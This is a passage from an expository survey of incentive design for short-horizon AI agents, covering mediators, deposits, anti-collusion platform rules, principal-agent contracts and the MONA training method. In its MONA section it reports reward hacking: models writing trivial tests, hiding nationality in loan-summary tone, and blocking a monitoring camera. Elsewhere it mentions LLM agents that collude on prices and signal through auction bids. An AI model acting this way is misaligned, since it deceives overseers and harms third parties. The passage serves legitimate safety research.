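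A lenient mediator might contribute for two delegators even when the third agent stays out. The third would earn 2 by staying out and 1.5 by joining, so it would stay out. To make joining worthwhile, the mediator must contribute only if all three delegate, which means one refusal ends cooperation for everybody. If ten agents each delegate 90 per cent of the time, independently, all ten delegate only about 35 per cent of the time.

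Some mediators punish a player who refuses to delegate by having the delegators hurt that player as much as possible. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a restaurant booking platform. When one diner declines to let the platform choose, it sends all the other diners to the restaurant that diner picked, and most of them go hungry. In the data example, carrying out the threat doesn't hurt the delegator, because withholding is its best reply to a defector anyway, but harsher threats can make delegating dangerous.

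McAleer and colleagues propose a gentler design. Each agent submits the action it would take on its own and states whether it delegates. The mediator calculates what each delegator would earn from those actions, then looks for actions that raise the delegators' total without making any of them worse off. If both data agents submit "defect" and delegate, the mediator has them both cooperate. In two-player games, an agent never loses by delegating to this mediator, but with more players it can still do better by not delegating.

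McAleer and colleagues simulated learning agents playing small random games. The punishing mediator did worse as the number of players or actions grew, and few agents delegated to it when there were many actions. The gentler mediator did better, but it needs each agent's payoff for each outcome. When it had the wrong payoffs, agents stopped delegating and welfare fell to the level reached without a mediator.

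### What an agent must trust

The agents must be able to read the plan and believe it, including what happens when someone stays out. Suppose B delegates, but A suspects that the platform secretly favours B and might share A's data while withholding B's, leaving A with 0. Delegating is still better for A than defecting, which earns 1, if the chance of betrayal is below one half. If mutual defection paid 1.9, A would tolerate a chance of no more than 5 per cent. The better an agent can do without the mediator, the more it needs to trust the mediator before delegating.

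The mediator must also control everything about the delegated action that affects payoffs. Ivanov and colleagues note that in their model an agent cannot pretend to commit and then deviate, so it can avoid the commitment only by refusing it. In practice, software has to enforce this. Otherwise, a data agent might delegate delivery and then supply a worthless file, or a seller might delegate its list price but email discount codes to buyers.

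Ivanov and colleagues also allow a commitment to last for several steps, which gives the mediator more power to raise welfare. But a myopic agent considers only the first step, so it would accept a week-long commitment that began with a useful exchange and then required it to give away its data. A platform that serves short-horizon agents should therefore limit each delegation to a single transaction, or ask the principal to approve anything longer.

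Capable language models can use mediators to cooperate. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested recovered about 70 per cent of the gain from cooperation when they could propose mediators and vote on them, compared with 7 per cent when they had no mechanism.

### Escrow, deposits and exclusion

Online platforms already offer escrow, a simple form of mediation. Each data agent uploads its file, and the platform releases the files only when both have arrived. An agent that uploads nothing receives nothing, so it earns 1 instead of the 3 it could earn by exploiting a cooperator without escrow.

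Escrow doesn't refund the cost of preparing the data. If B uploads nothing, A gets its file back but has still spent 1 and ends up with 0. A therefore uploads only if it thinks B will upload at least half the time. Escrow removes the temptation to cheat but leaves the risk of wasted work. A mediator removes both if it prepares the data itself after both agents have delegated to it.

Platforms can cover the remaining risk by requiring a deposit that an agent forfeits if the platform finds a breach. The threshold is the same as for a fine. For a gain from breach of g, a chance q of catching a breach and a chance f of a wrong accusation, the deposit must exceed

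g/(q − f).

Honest agents also lose money to wrong accusations. If the platform keeps forfeited deposits, an honest agent loses f times the deposit on average. With a gain from breach of 1, the figures are:

| Chance of catching a breach | Chance of a wrong accusation | Deposit must exceed | Average loss to an honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 0% | 4 | 0 |
| 25% | 5% | 5 | 0.25 |
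| 25% | 10% | 6.7 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 15% | 10 | 1.5 |

Cooperation is worth 1 to each data agent, so in the last row honest agents would do better not to join. In this example, the scheme is worth joining only if the platform is more than twice as likely to accuse a cheat as an honest agent. The platform could give the forfeited deposit to the other party. Honest agents would then gain as much from wrong accusations as they lose, on average, but each agent would have a reason to accuse the other falsely.

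One deposit can cover many deals if it grows with the number of deals open at once. Suppose an agent gains 1 from cheating in a deal, and so 10 from cheating in ten. If the platform catches each breach with probability 25 per cent and takes the whole deposit at the first one it finds, a deposit of about 10.6 is enough to deter the agent, whereas ten separate deposits would total 40. Pooling also makes mistakes more expensive. With a 5 per cent chance of a wrong accusation on each deal, an honest agent would have about a 40 per cent chance of losing the whole deposit over ten deals.

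A myopic agent may refuse to post a deposit. An agent with δ of 0 gives no weight to a refund next week, so it treats the deposit as a loss today. Its principal can post the deposit instead, but then somebody must make the agent care about losing it.

Exclusion from the platform also does little to deter a myopic agent, which ignores the loss of future business, but it still protects others. If the platform catches one breach in four and expels the offender, an agent that always cheats completes four bad deals on average. This protection works only if the platform knows whose agent it has expelled. If the principal can register a new agent for a fee of 2, exclusion costs the principal at most 2. For exclusion to matter, the platform therefore has to tie each agent's account to a person or firm.

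### Platform rules that make high prices harder to sustain

The mediator that helps data agents can also help sellers collude. Suppose two sellers can each let a mediator set their price. If both do, it charges the monopoly price. If only one does, it sets that seller's price equal to cost. A seller that refuses earns nothing, while two that delegate earn 50 each, even if they place no value on future profits (δ = 0). A pricing service shared by rival sellers could play this role. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued the software firm RealPage, alleging that its pricing system had helped landlords coordinate rent increases.

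A platform can refuse to host such a service, but sellers may still reach high prices on their own. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) proposed that platforms respond by steering buyers to cheaper sellers, which might help by making undercutting more profitable. Suppose that without steering, each seller earns 50 a day at a high price, 60 on a day when it undercuts its rival, and 30 a day during a price war. The gain from undercutting is 10 and the daily loss afterwards is 20, so the high price survives if the discount factor δ is at least 10/(10 + 20), or 1/3.

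Suppose the platform shows buyers mainly the cheaper seller. Undercutting then earns a seller 90, but steering also makes a price war fiercer, so each seller earns only 10 in it. The gain and the daily loss are both 40, and the threshold rises to 1/2. The platform can raise the threshold further by taking price history into account. If, for one more day, it keeps favouring the seller that cut its price first, that seller earns 90 twice before the war begins, and the threshold rises to about 0.71.

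Patient firms would still pass these tests, so evidence from software that learns to set prices is more useful. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) simulated two sellers that learn by trial and error with a δ of 0.95. They scored each market on a collusion index, where 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. Over 20 runs, sellers averaged 0.88 without any intervention, 0.07 if they had trained under steering by current price, and 0.04 if they had trained under steering by price history.

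Sivachandran and Paleja measured these results after switching the steering off, so the scores show whether competitive behaviour outlasts the rule, not how well the rule works while it operates. Profits also understate the sellers' prices. Under steering by current price, one seller charged 1.45 and the other 1.72, compared with a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.93. The more expensive seller lost customers, which kept profits low, but the average posted price was still about a quarter of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

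Brero, Mibuari and colleagues (2022) had the platform learn its rule by reinforcement learning. They modelled the platform as a leader that commits to a rule, and the sellers' algorithms then adapt to it. Such a platform can search for rules that still work after the sellers adapt. Like a platform that steers buyers, it needs the authority to change the market's rules.

### Taking apart learned retaliation

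Sivachandran and Paleja's own method, CURB, works within the sellers' learning process and requires no platform. It targets the threat of retaliation that sustains a high price. Over the last 500 rounds, CURB compares how each seller responded right after its rival charged a low price with how it responded right after the rival charged a high one. It scores the difference from 0 (the same responses) to 1 (no overlap) and reduces the seller's training reward in proportion to the score, which discourages the seller from learning to retaliate.

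A penalty alone isn't enough, because two sellers that always charge the monopoly price and never react to each other would score 0. The program therefore also feeds each seller invented experiences in which it cuts its price and the rival does nothing. The penalty alone partly reduced collusion, and the invented experiences alone barely reduced it. Together they brought the index to 0.003 when the largest possible penalty was 20 per cent of a seller's monopoly profit. They had little effect when the maximum was 5 per cent, and with three sellers the maximum had to be 50 per cent to bring the index near zero.

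Because the measure uses only public prices, a platform could compute it too and investigate sellers with high scores. It would need to be careful because a seller that matches a rival's discount just to keep its customers also scores above 0. If the data agents relied on grim trigger, the penalty would also remove the threat that keeps them honest. Sivachandran and Paleja suggest that a designer can avoid this by choosing which actions count as defection, so that the penalty falls only on coordination that harms third parties. Their proof covers only two sellers and only collusion sustained by punishment.

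### Fixed fines and damages

A platform can also fine sellers directly for high prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, describes markets in which a language model acted as a warden and fined the language models that set prices. The fines were generally a few per cent of profit. They reduced collusion slightly, and under some instructions to the sellers they did not reduce it. Profits stayed above the competitive level with both two and three sellers.

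Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, had more success with a formula. Two copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds, with seven runs per condition. One set of instructions told the sellers to avoid actions that undermine profitability, and another reminded them that lower prices sell more. Garra's collusion index uses prices instead of profits, with 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. Over the last 50 rounds it averaged:

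| Condition | Index, "protect profitability" | Runs above the competitive price | Index, "lower prices sell more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | −0.17 |
| Warning that a regulator is watching | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | −0.04 |
| Damages | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | −0.09 |
| Third seller with random prices | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | −0.57 |

The third seller drew its prices at random from a narrow range around the old competitive price. Adding it lowered the competitive benchmark, and Garra measured the last row against the lower benchmark. Garra calls the estimates exploratory because they come from one model and few runs.

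The damages rule keeps a running total of each seller's overcharge, which is the quantity sold times the amount by which its price exceeds the competitive price. Each round, the rule multiplies this total by the chance of detection, which rises with the average price over the last 25 rounds, and subtracts the result from the seller's profit. The sellers did not know about the rule and saw only their reduced profits.

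Garra did not test a fixed fine. The case for damages comes from a 2005 model by Joseph Harrington, in which fixed fines alone leave the long-run cartel price unchanged, while damages lower it. Garra's formulas show the difference. The table gives each seller's profit per round if both keep the same price, first with an expected fine of 5 for any price above the competitive one, and then with the damages rule:

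| Price | No penalty | Fixed fine | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive (1.47) | 22.3 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Halfway (1.70) | 30.4 | 25.4 | 26.6 |
| Monopoly (1.93) | 33.7 | 28.7 | 17.4 |

The fixed fine is the same at the halfway price and the monopoly price, so the monopoly price remains the best for the sellers. An expected fine above about 11.5 would remove their gain from collusion, but a smaller one doesn't lower the price that is best for them. The damages rule takes about 39 per cent of the overcharge at the halfway price and 99 per cent at the monopoly price, which makes the monopoly price worse for sellers than competing. They can still profit from some overcharging, because the rule has little effect on small price increases.

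This may also explain why the warden did so little. Garra's penalties averaged only 4.7 per cent of profit in the last 50 rounds under the first instructions, similar to the warden's fines, but Garra's would have risen steeply if prices had risen. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Garra's rule is poorly suited to myopic sellers. Only a tenth of the eventual penalty for an overcharge arrives in the same round. The running total carries the rest into later rounds, and a seller with δ of 0 would ignore it.

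### What the platform earns

All these rules assume that the platform wants low prices. Whether it does depends partly on how it charges. A platform that takes a percentage of sales revenue gains from a price rise whenever a 1 per cent increase in price reduces the number of units sold by less than 1 per cent.

In Garra's simulated market, the two sellers together sell about 94 units at the competitive price and 73 at the monopoly price. A 10 per cent commission earns the platform 13.9 at the competitive price and 14.0 at the monopoly price, so a full cartel barely changes its income. Its commission peaks at 14.8 when both sellers charge about 1.73, a little over halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Restoring competition from that point would cut the platform's income by about 6 per cent, and the platform would also have to pay for the monitoring.

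A platform that charged a flat fee of 0.15 per unit sold would earn 14.1 at the competitive price and 10.9 at the monopoly price. A cartel would cut the platform's income by almost a quarter, giving the platform good reason to break it up. Competition between platforms can have a similar effect if buyers leave for a cheaper one, but the effect would be weaker if sellers charged the same high prices everywhere.

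A platform that keeps forfeited deposits earns more when it makes more accusations. In the example with a 5 per cent chance of wrong accusation, it earns 0.25 on average from each honest agent's deal. Sending forfeited deposits to someone who has no say in the accusations removes the platform's incentive to accuse more often.

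## Principals who pay short-horizon agents for long-run results

Fines, deposits and mediators can stop a myopic agent from cheating, but they give it no reason to do work whose benefits come later. A principal who cares about those benefits can pay the agent for that work now.

Suppose a machine needs maintenance, which costs the agent 1 now and brings the principal 3 next period. If the principal promises to pay 2 next period, the agent accepts only if its discount factor δ is at least 1/2. An agent with δ of 0 turns down any promise of later payment, however large, but will do the work if the principal pays slightly more than 1 today. A principal with a discount factor of 0.95 values next period's 3 at 2.85 today, so it gains about 1.85.

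This is simple if the principal can see the work. If it sees only the result, which arrives next period, it has to base payment on something it can observe today that predicts the result. Suppose a maintained machine passes inspection 90 per cent of the time and a neglected one 30 per cent, and the principal pays w for a pass. The agent does the work if 0.9w − 1 ≥ 0.3w, so w must be at least 1.67. The principal then pays 1.5 on average, the agent keeps 0.5 more than the work cost it, and the principal's gain falls to 1.35. If neglected machines passed 60 per cent of the time, w would have to be 3.33, the average payment would be 3, and the principal would do better without maintenance.

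An easy way to pass the inspection does more harm than noise in the inspection. If polishing the machine costs the agent 0.2 and gets it through inspection 90 per cent of the time, the agent will polish it instead of maintaining it, whatever the principal pays. Raising the payment w makes both options more attractive by the same amount, so only a better inspection helps.

### Contracts that both sides learn

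*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting et al., 2024) extends contracts of this kind to long sequences of decisions. In each state, the principal offers a contract that lists a payment for every outcome it might observe. The agent sees the contract and chooses an action that the principal can't see. The action affects how likely each outcome is, and the outcome determines the payment, the principal's reward and the next state. Payments can't be negative, so the principal can't fine the agent.

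Finding good contracts is a bilevel problem, meaning that one problem is nested inside another. The inner problem is to find the agent's best action in each state, given the principal's contracts. The outer problem is to find the contracts that bring the principal the most reward over the whole game, net of payments, given the agent's responses. For each action, the principal calculates the cheapest contract that would make the agent choose it, then picks the action that is worth most after payment. New contracts change the agent's best actions, so the algorithm alternates between the two problems.

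Ivanov and colleagues prove that if the game ends after T steps, the procedure reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds. The first round gets the last step right because there are no later steps to misjudge. Each following round can then get the step before it right, back to the start. If the principal can observe actions and begins by offering nothing, one round is enough.

In games that never end, the procedure can cycle indefinitely. Ivanov and colleagues give an example with two states and a δ of 0.9. Leaving the first state takes effort that costs the agent 1, and the principal calculates that paying 1.25 for the right outcome will induce it. Once the agent expects that offer whenever it is in the first state, staying there becomes more attractive, and the payment needed to induce effort rises to 1.65. The principal finds this too expensive and withdraws the offer.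 The agent then stops expecting it, so 1.25 looks sufficient again and the cycle repeats.

A myopic agent would end the cycle, because its price would stay at 1.25 whatever the principal planned to offer later. An agent with δ of 0 responds only to today's contract, so the principal can work out its responses once and then solve an ordinary planning problem. Ivanov and colleagues do not prove this, since their model gives the principal and the agent the same discount factor. *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which studies far-sighted agents, also suggests that the myopic case is simpler. An agent whose actions are hidden often earns a surplus over its costs, such as the 0.5 in the inspection example. A far-sighted agent may therefore act badly today to reach a state where it can earn more surplus, while a myopic agent has no such motive.

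However, a principal can't influence a myopic agent with promises or threats about later contracts. In another example from Ivanov and colleagues, the principal pays 1 for a good outcome at each of two steps. If it could commit to paying nothing at the second step after a bad outcome at the first, a far-sighted agent would accept 0.9 at the first step, and the principal's total would rise from 1 to 1.04. A myopic agent would still need to be offered 1.

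Agents may also misjudge how their actions affect outcomes. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the principal has to infer the agent's beliefs about these effects before it can design suitable contracts. In the maintenance example, an agent that thinks a neglected machine passes half the time must be paid 2.5 for a pass instead of 1.67, even if its belief is wrong. With a myopic agent, the principal needs to know only what the agent believes about today's pay. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) lets agents reject contracts they expect to lose money on, and a myopic agent counts only today's losses.

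Information can sometimes replace pay. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (2021) models a far-sighted principal that knows something a myopic agent doesn't and commits to a rule for what to tell it. Suppose that on 30 per cent of days an unmaintained machine breaks down the same day, which costs the agent 2, and only the principal knows which days these are. Maintenance costs the agent 1, so it services the machine only if it thinks a breakdown is at least 50 per cent likely. If the principal says nothing, the agent never services the machine, and if the principal reveals everything, the agent services it on 30 per cent of days. But the principal can say "service it" on every breakdown day and on an equal number of safe days. A breakdown is then exactly 50 per cent likely when the agent hears this, so obeying is at least as good for it as ignoring the message, and it services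 the machine unpaid on 60 per cent of days.

### Paying agents out of a dilemma

The principal can also be an outsider that wants the agents to cooperate. In the data example, promising slightly more than 1 to any agent that shares its data works at any δ, just as a fine of that size did. But the principal pays about 2 a day to raise the agents' joint payoff by 2, whereas a fine costs nothing when everybody complies. A principal that can't impose fines must either have its own reason to want cooperation or charge the agents for taking part.

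Ivanov and colleagues show why the principal should also promise to pay an agent that cooperates alone. In their prisoner's dilemma, paying the agents only when both cooperate makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too. Promising to compensate a lone cooperator removes the mutual defection equilibrium. The principal never has to make that payment, because both agents cooperate.

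Ivanov and colleagues tested this approach in the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a 7 × 7 grid for 50 steps. An agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. The total is highest if each collects only its own colour, but self-interested learners take both. The principal recommended an action to each agent at every step and paid it for following the recommendation. During training, the principal achieved the highest possible total by paying out just over 30 per cent of what the agents earned. The researchers then trained new, selfish agents under the finished payment scheme. These agents followed 80 to 90 per cent of the recommendations and earned nearly the same total. Paying out the same budget in constant proportion to the agents' earnings did much worse.

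On a smaller 3 × 3 grid, the new agents found ways to earn 5 to 10 per cent more than by following the recommendations, and total earnings fell short. Raising payments by 10 per cent of total earnings fixed this. A small error in a contract can change an agent's choice completely, so a principal that estimates the agent's values imperfectly has to pay extra as a safety margin.

The agents in the Coin Game had a discount factor δ of 0.99, so the experiment doesn't test whether the principal can guide myopic agents. An agent with a δ of 0 wouldn't walk towards a coin three squares away. The principal would have to pay for each step, using its own estimate of what the step was worth.

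### Approval as pay

A principal that trains its own agent doesn't need to pay it, because it can add its estimate of an action's long-run value directly to the training reward. In a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA). Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward plus an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In the maintenance example, the immediate reward is −1 and the approval might be 2.85, so an agent with δ of 0 learns to do the work.

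The purpose is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want. If no later reward counts towards an early action, training gives the agent no reason to set up a trick that pays off later. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The overseer checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the task. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Under MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.
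- A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, it did about as well as anyone could without knowing nationality.
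- A simulated agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole while a camera watched, and the camera ended the task after one box. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. The myopic agent pushed in one.

The overseer must base its approval on a prediction of what an action will lead to, not on what actually happens. In a variation on the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The hidden signals came back, because the agent could again earn reward by influencing the later decision. At the extreme, an overseer that waits for the final result and credits every earlier action with it is doing ordinary training.

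This limits how a principal can pay for maintenance. It can base payment on today's inspection or an engineer's forecast. But if it uses next year's breakdown record to adjust the agent's training on today's work, it restores the long horizon it meant to remove.

The agent's performance also depends on the quality of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a myopic agent with perfect approval does as well as the best far-sighted agent. If the approval instead reflects how an expert would continue, the agent does at least as well as that expert. In the camera experiment, agents with noisy approval needed a longer horizon to perform well, but too long a horizon brought back the camera-blocking.

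*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent follow-up, used data that the DeepMind team released from a neural-network version of the camera experiment. Ordinary training led to reward hacking 91.5 per cent of the time. MONA with exact approval led to none and produced the intended behaviour 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath then replaced exact approval with scores from a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best run still showed no hacking but produced the intended behaviour only 11.9 per cent of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the short training may explain much of the gap.

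The main drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can still catch most reward hacking by monitoring. MONA also doesn't prevent one-step tricks, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. An agent can also gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), another Google DeepMind paper, accepts that a very powerful agent could exploit approval but argues that myopic training still greatly reduces the opportunities.

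### When the principal wants high prices

A principal that supplies foresight to a myopic agent can also enable collusion. In the earlier example, two sellers share a monopoly profit of 100 a day. Suppose one of them uses a myopic pricing agent, and the other will start a permanent price war if undercut. On its own, the agent would undercut, taking almost 100 today instead of 50. Now suppose its overseer has a discount factor of 0.9 and adds approval for future profits, which are worth 450 if the agent keeps the high price and nothing if it undercuts. The agent compares 500 with almost 100 and keeps the price high, even though its own δ is 0.

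Perfect approval provably reproduces the best far-sighted behaviour, and against this rival the best behaviour is to collude. Short-horizon training therefore rules out collusion sustained by retaliation only if the overseer ignores rivals' reactions when giving approval. The overseer could still give credit for keeping stock or satisfying customers, and value future sales at the competitive price.

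Farquhar and colleagues tried to test whether MONA prevents agents from colluding. Two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each valued the item more in half of them. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at a very low price, and MONA to teach them to compete. The agents did compete under MONA, but they also ended up competing under ordinary training, after trying ways to coordinate such as hiding their price limits in the size of their opening bids. The researchers suspect that problems with the training setup kept collusion from lasting, and they call the results inconclusive because there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

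### One principal, several agents

When several agents work for one principal, the principal may see only their combined output. Each agent has an incentive to leave the work to others, because it supplies all of its own effort but receives only part of the benefit. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026), which studies contracts for this situation, traces the problem to work by the economist Bengt Holmström in 1982.

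Suppose two agents can each work at a cost of 1. Their project succeeds with probability 0.9 if both work, 0.5 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. If the principal pays each agent w for success, working raises an agent's expected pay by 0.4w, so w must be at least 2.5. At that minimum, with both agents working, the principal pays 4.5 on average. Joint pay also gives agents a reason to help each other. If A could fix a problem in B's work at a cost of 0.5 and so raise the chance of success by 0.3, A's expected gain would be 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. Pay that depended only on A's own part would give A no reason to help.

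Alternatively, suppose the principal can see which agent produced more and gives that agent a prize P, or P/2 to each if they tie. An agent earns P − 1 by working while the other slacks, and P/2 if both slack, so any prize above 2 makes working the best choice for a myopic agent. But if both work, each earns only P/2 − 1, so both would be better off agreeing to slack and split the prize. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, except that here the agents' cooperation would hurt the principal.

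Patient agents can sustain this agreement by threatening to go back to work for good if either breaks it. An agent that breaks it gains P/2 − 1 once and loses 1 on every later day. To prevent the agreement, the principal has to offer a prize above 2/(1 − δ), which is 4 if δ is 0.5 and 20 if δ is 0.9. Short horizons can therefore make competition between agents much cheaper for the principal.

### Side contracts against the principal

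Jean Tirole's 1986 model of hierarchies adds a supervisor, who sometimes finds evidence about an agent that the principal doesn't have, and who can hide that evidence but can't invent it. Suppose the agent loses 2 whenever the supervisor reports evidence that it neglected its work. The agent would pay up to 2 to have the evidence hidden, so the principal can prevent the bribe by paying the supervisor slightly more than 2 for each piece of evidence. Tirole showed that the principal loses nothing by considering only contracts that leave no room for bribes, because it can build anything a side contract between the supervisor and the agent would achieve into its own contract.

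The model assumes that the agent and the supervisor will keep their side contract, although no court would enforce a bribe. Economists often justify this assumption by pointing to reputation or a long relationship. In the late 1990s, David Martimort instead modelled self-enforcing side agreements, in which what colluders can achieve depends on how much they value their future dealings.

Suppose that evidence turns up on half of all days and the agent pays the supervisor a bribe b after the supervisor has hidden it. If the agent ever refuses to pay, the supervisor reports everything from then on. The agent therefore pays only if b(1 − δ) ≤ ½δ(2 − b), which puts the largest bribe the supervisor can count on at 2δ/(2 − δ). The principal has to offer more than this for evidence:

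| Agent's δ | Reward for evidence must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.64 |
| Any, if an outsider enforces the bribe | 2 |

A supervisor can't trust a myopic agent's promise to pay a bribe later, so even a tiny reward keeps the supervisor honest. If the agent pays first, the supervisor's patience matters instead, because a myopic supervisor would take the bribe and report the evidence anyway. If an outside party could enforce the bribe, the full cost of 2 would return even if both the agent and the supervisor were completely myopic.

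Principals can also choose which agents work together. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) gave competing language-model agents tools for secret cooperation that worked only if both agents activated them. One model's refusals blocked most of the alliances that other models sought. Pairing each agent with a supervisor built on a model that tends to refuse collusion could therefore protect the principal even if the agents are far-sighted.

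### Side agreements that help the principal

The economist Hideshi Itoh showed in the early 1990s that a principal can gain when agents who observe each other's effort make agreements about it.

In the joint project, the principal has to pay each myopic agent 2.5 for success because neither can rely on the other to work. If the agents can see each other's effort and a third party enforces their agreement to work, they choose between both working and both slacking. Working then raises the chance of success by 0.8 instead of 0.4, so a payment of 1.25 each is enough, and the principal's average payment falls from 4.5 to 2.25 in total.

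Holmström and Paul Milgrom reached a related conclusion in 1990. Agreements between agents may help the principal in ways it couldn't manage alone if the agents can base them on effort that the principal can't see. If they can base them only on results that the principal also sees, the agreements may instead undo its incentives. For example, if the principal pays each of two agents for its own results and they agree to split their pay equally as insurance, each keeps only half the reward for its own effort.

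Patient agents can sustain a helpful agreement without an enforcer by working as long as the other does. The payment each needs for success is then 2.5/(1 + δ), so patience lowers the cost of joint pay while it raises the cost of a prize:

| Agents' δ | Prize must exceed | Average bill for joint pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 2.4 |

The two columns describe different tasks, so only the directions of their results are comparable. A principal with myopic agents benefits from making them compete if it can tell which one did better. If it can see only their joint result, it loses the cheap cooperation that patient agents would provide.

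The principal could try to recover this by enforcing the agents' agreement and fining whichever one slacked. But the only witness is the other agent. If that agent receives the fine, it has a reason to accuse falsely, just as an agent that receives forfeited deposits does, and if it doesn't, it has no reason to report a real breach.

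## Experiments with learning agents and language models

A contract or a mediator can make cooperation an equilibrium for agents that reason perfectly. Agents that learn by trial and error, and language models that read a description of a game, may still fail to find that equilibrium. Researchers have tested both kinds of agent, mostly in small games.

### Learning to propose and sign contracts

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, tested their payment contracts on agents that learn by reinforcement. They used five games, each with two, four and eight agents:

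| Game | Conflict | Payment under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting pays more, whatever the others do | Defectors pay the others |
| Public goods | Each unit invested returns 1.2 units, split among everybody | Agents pay the others for what they don't invest |
| Harvest | Apples grow back faster if others are nearby, but each agent wants to pick them now | Agents pay the others for picking an apple with few others around it |
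| Cleanup | Apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing | The others pay an agent for each piece of waste it removes |
| Emergency Merge | Cars hold up an ambulance, which loses 100 for every step of delay while a car loses 1 | The ambulance pays cars for staying behind it |

The researchers wrote the rule for each game, and one agent proposed only the size of the payment. The agents therefore never had to work out what a useful contract should cover.

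The researchers compared contracting with three other kinds of training. In separate training, each agent learns selfishly without contracts. Gifting lets an agent give some of its reward to another at any step, but not commit to a gift in advance. In joint training, a single program controls all the agents and learns to maximise their total reward. Joint training can still fall short of the highest possible total, because the program may not learn the best combination of actions. With eight agents and five possible actions each, it would have 390,625 combinations to explore.

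A standard learning algorithm that learned to propose contracts, accept them and play the game at the same time did well in the simpler games but fell behind in Cleanup with four and eight agents. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that early in training the agents don't yet know how to respond to a contract. An offer to pay for cleaning looks worthless when no agent has learned to clean for pay, so the proposer may give up on it too soon.

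Their remedy, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), splits training into two phases. In the first, which takes 90% of the training time, the program imposes randomly chosen contracts and the agents learn how to act under each one. In the second, the program freezes that behaviour and the agents learn only which contract to propose and whether to accept it. By then, the proposer can tell what each contract is worth.

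In Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge, MOCA matched or beat joint training in almost every case, often by a wide margin. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where separate training scored highest. The field was so large that two agents hardly got in each other's way, so a contract could do little to improve the outcome.

MOCA did worse than joint training in the public goods game, especially with more agents, while the standard algorithm did not. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that the best action there is trivial (invest everything), so it helps to settle early on a promising contract. MOCA may also have done worse because fewer random contracts work when there are more agents. With eight agents, an investor gets back only 0.15 of each unit, so investing is worthwhile only if the payment exceeds 0.85 per unit. Payments could range from 0 to 1.2, so fewer than a third of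 evenly spread random contracts would work, compared with two-thirds when there are two agents.

In the prisoner's dilemma, contracting reached the highest possible total with two, four and eight agents. With two agents, the payoffs are those of the data example, and the total drops from 4 to 3 if one defects. The total is much less informative with eight agents. Eight cooperators earn 8 each, or 64 in total. If seven agents defect and one cooperates, the defectors earn 9 each and the cooperator nothing, or 63 in total. A total close to the maximum could therefore come from a group in which almost everyone defects. Any fine between 1 and 8 makes that outcome an equilibrium too, because the lone cooperator receives the fines and a defector that switched would give up 9 to avoid a fine of at most 8.

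All the agents had a discount factor δ of 0.99, so the experiments don't test whether contracts work for myopic agents. Some of the contracts probably would work for them once in force. In Harvest, an apple is worth 1, the fine for picking it can be as high as 10, and the agent receives both at the same step. But in Cleanup, the agents that eat apples would have to give the cleaners reward now in return for apples later, so an agent with δ of 0 would never offer that contract.

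### Learning to run a mediator

In 2023, Ivanov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a mediator alongside the agents that could delegate to it. The simplest version was trained to maximise the total payoff of the agents that delegated. This was enough to produce cooperation in a two-player prisoner's dilemma. Without the mediator, the agents cooperated less than 1 per cent of the time. With it, they delegated about 96 per cent of the time, and when both delegated, it cooperated for them 98 per cent of the time.

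The same mediator failed in a public goods game with three agents. Like the lenient mediator described earlier, it contributed as soon as two agents had delegated. Every agent received two-thirds of a unit for each unit contributed, so the third agent gained 4/3 units by staying out but only 1 by joining.

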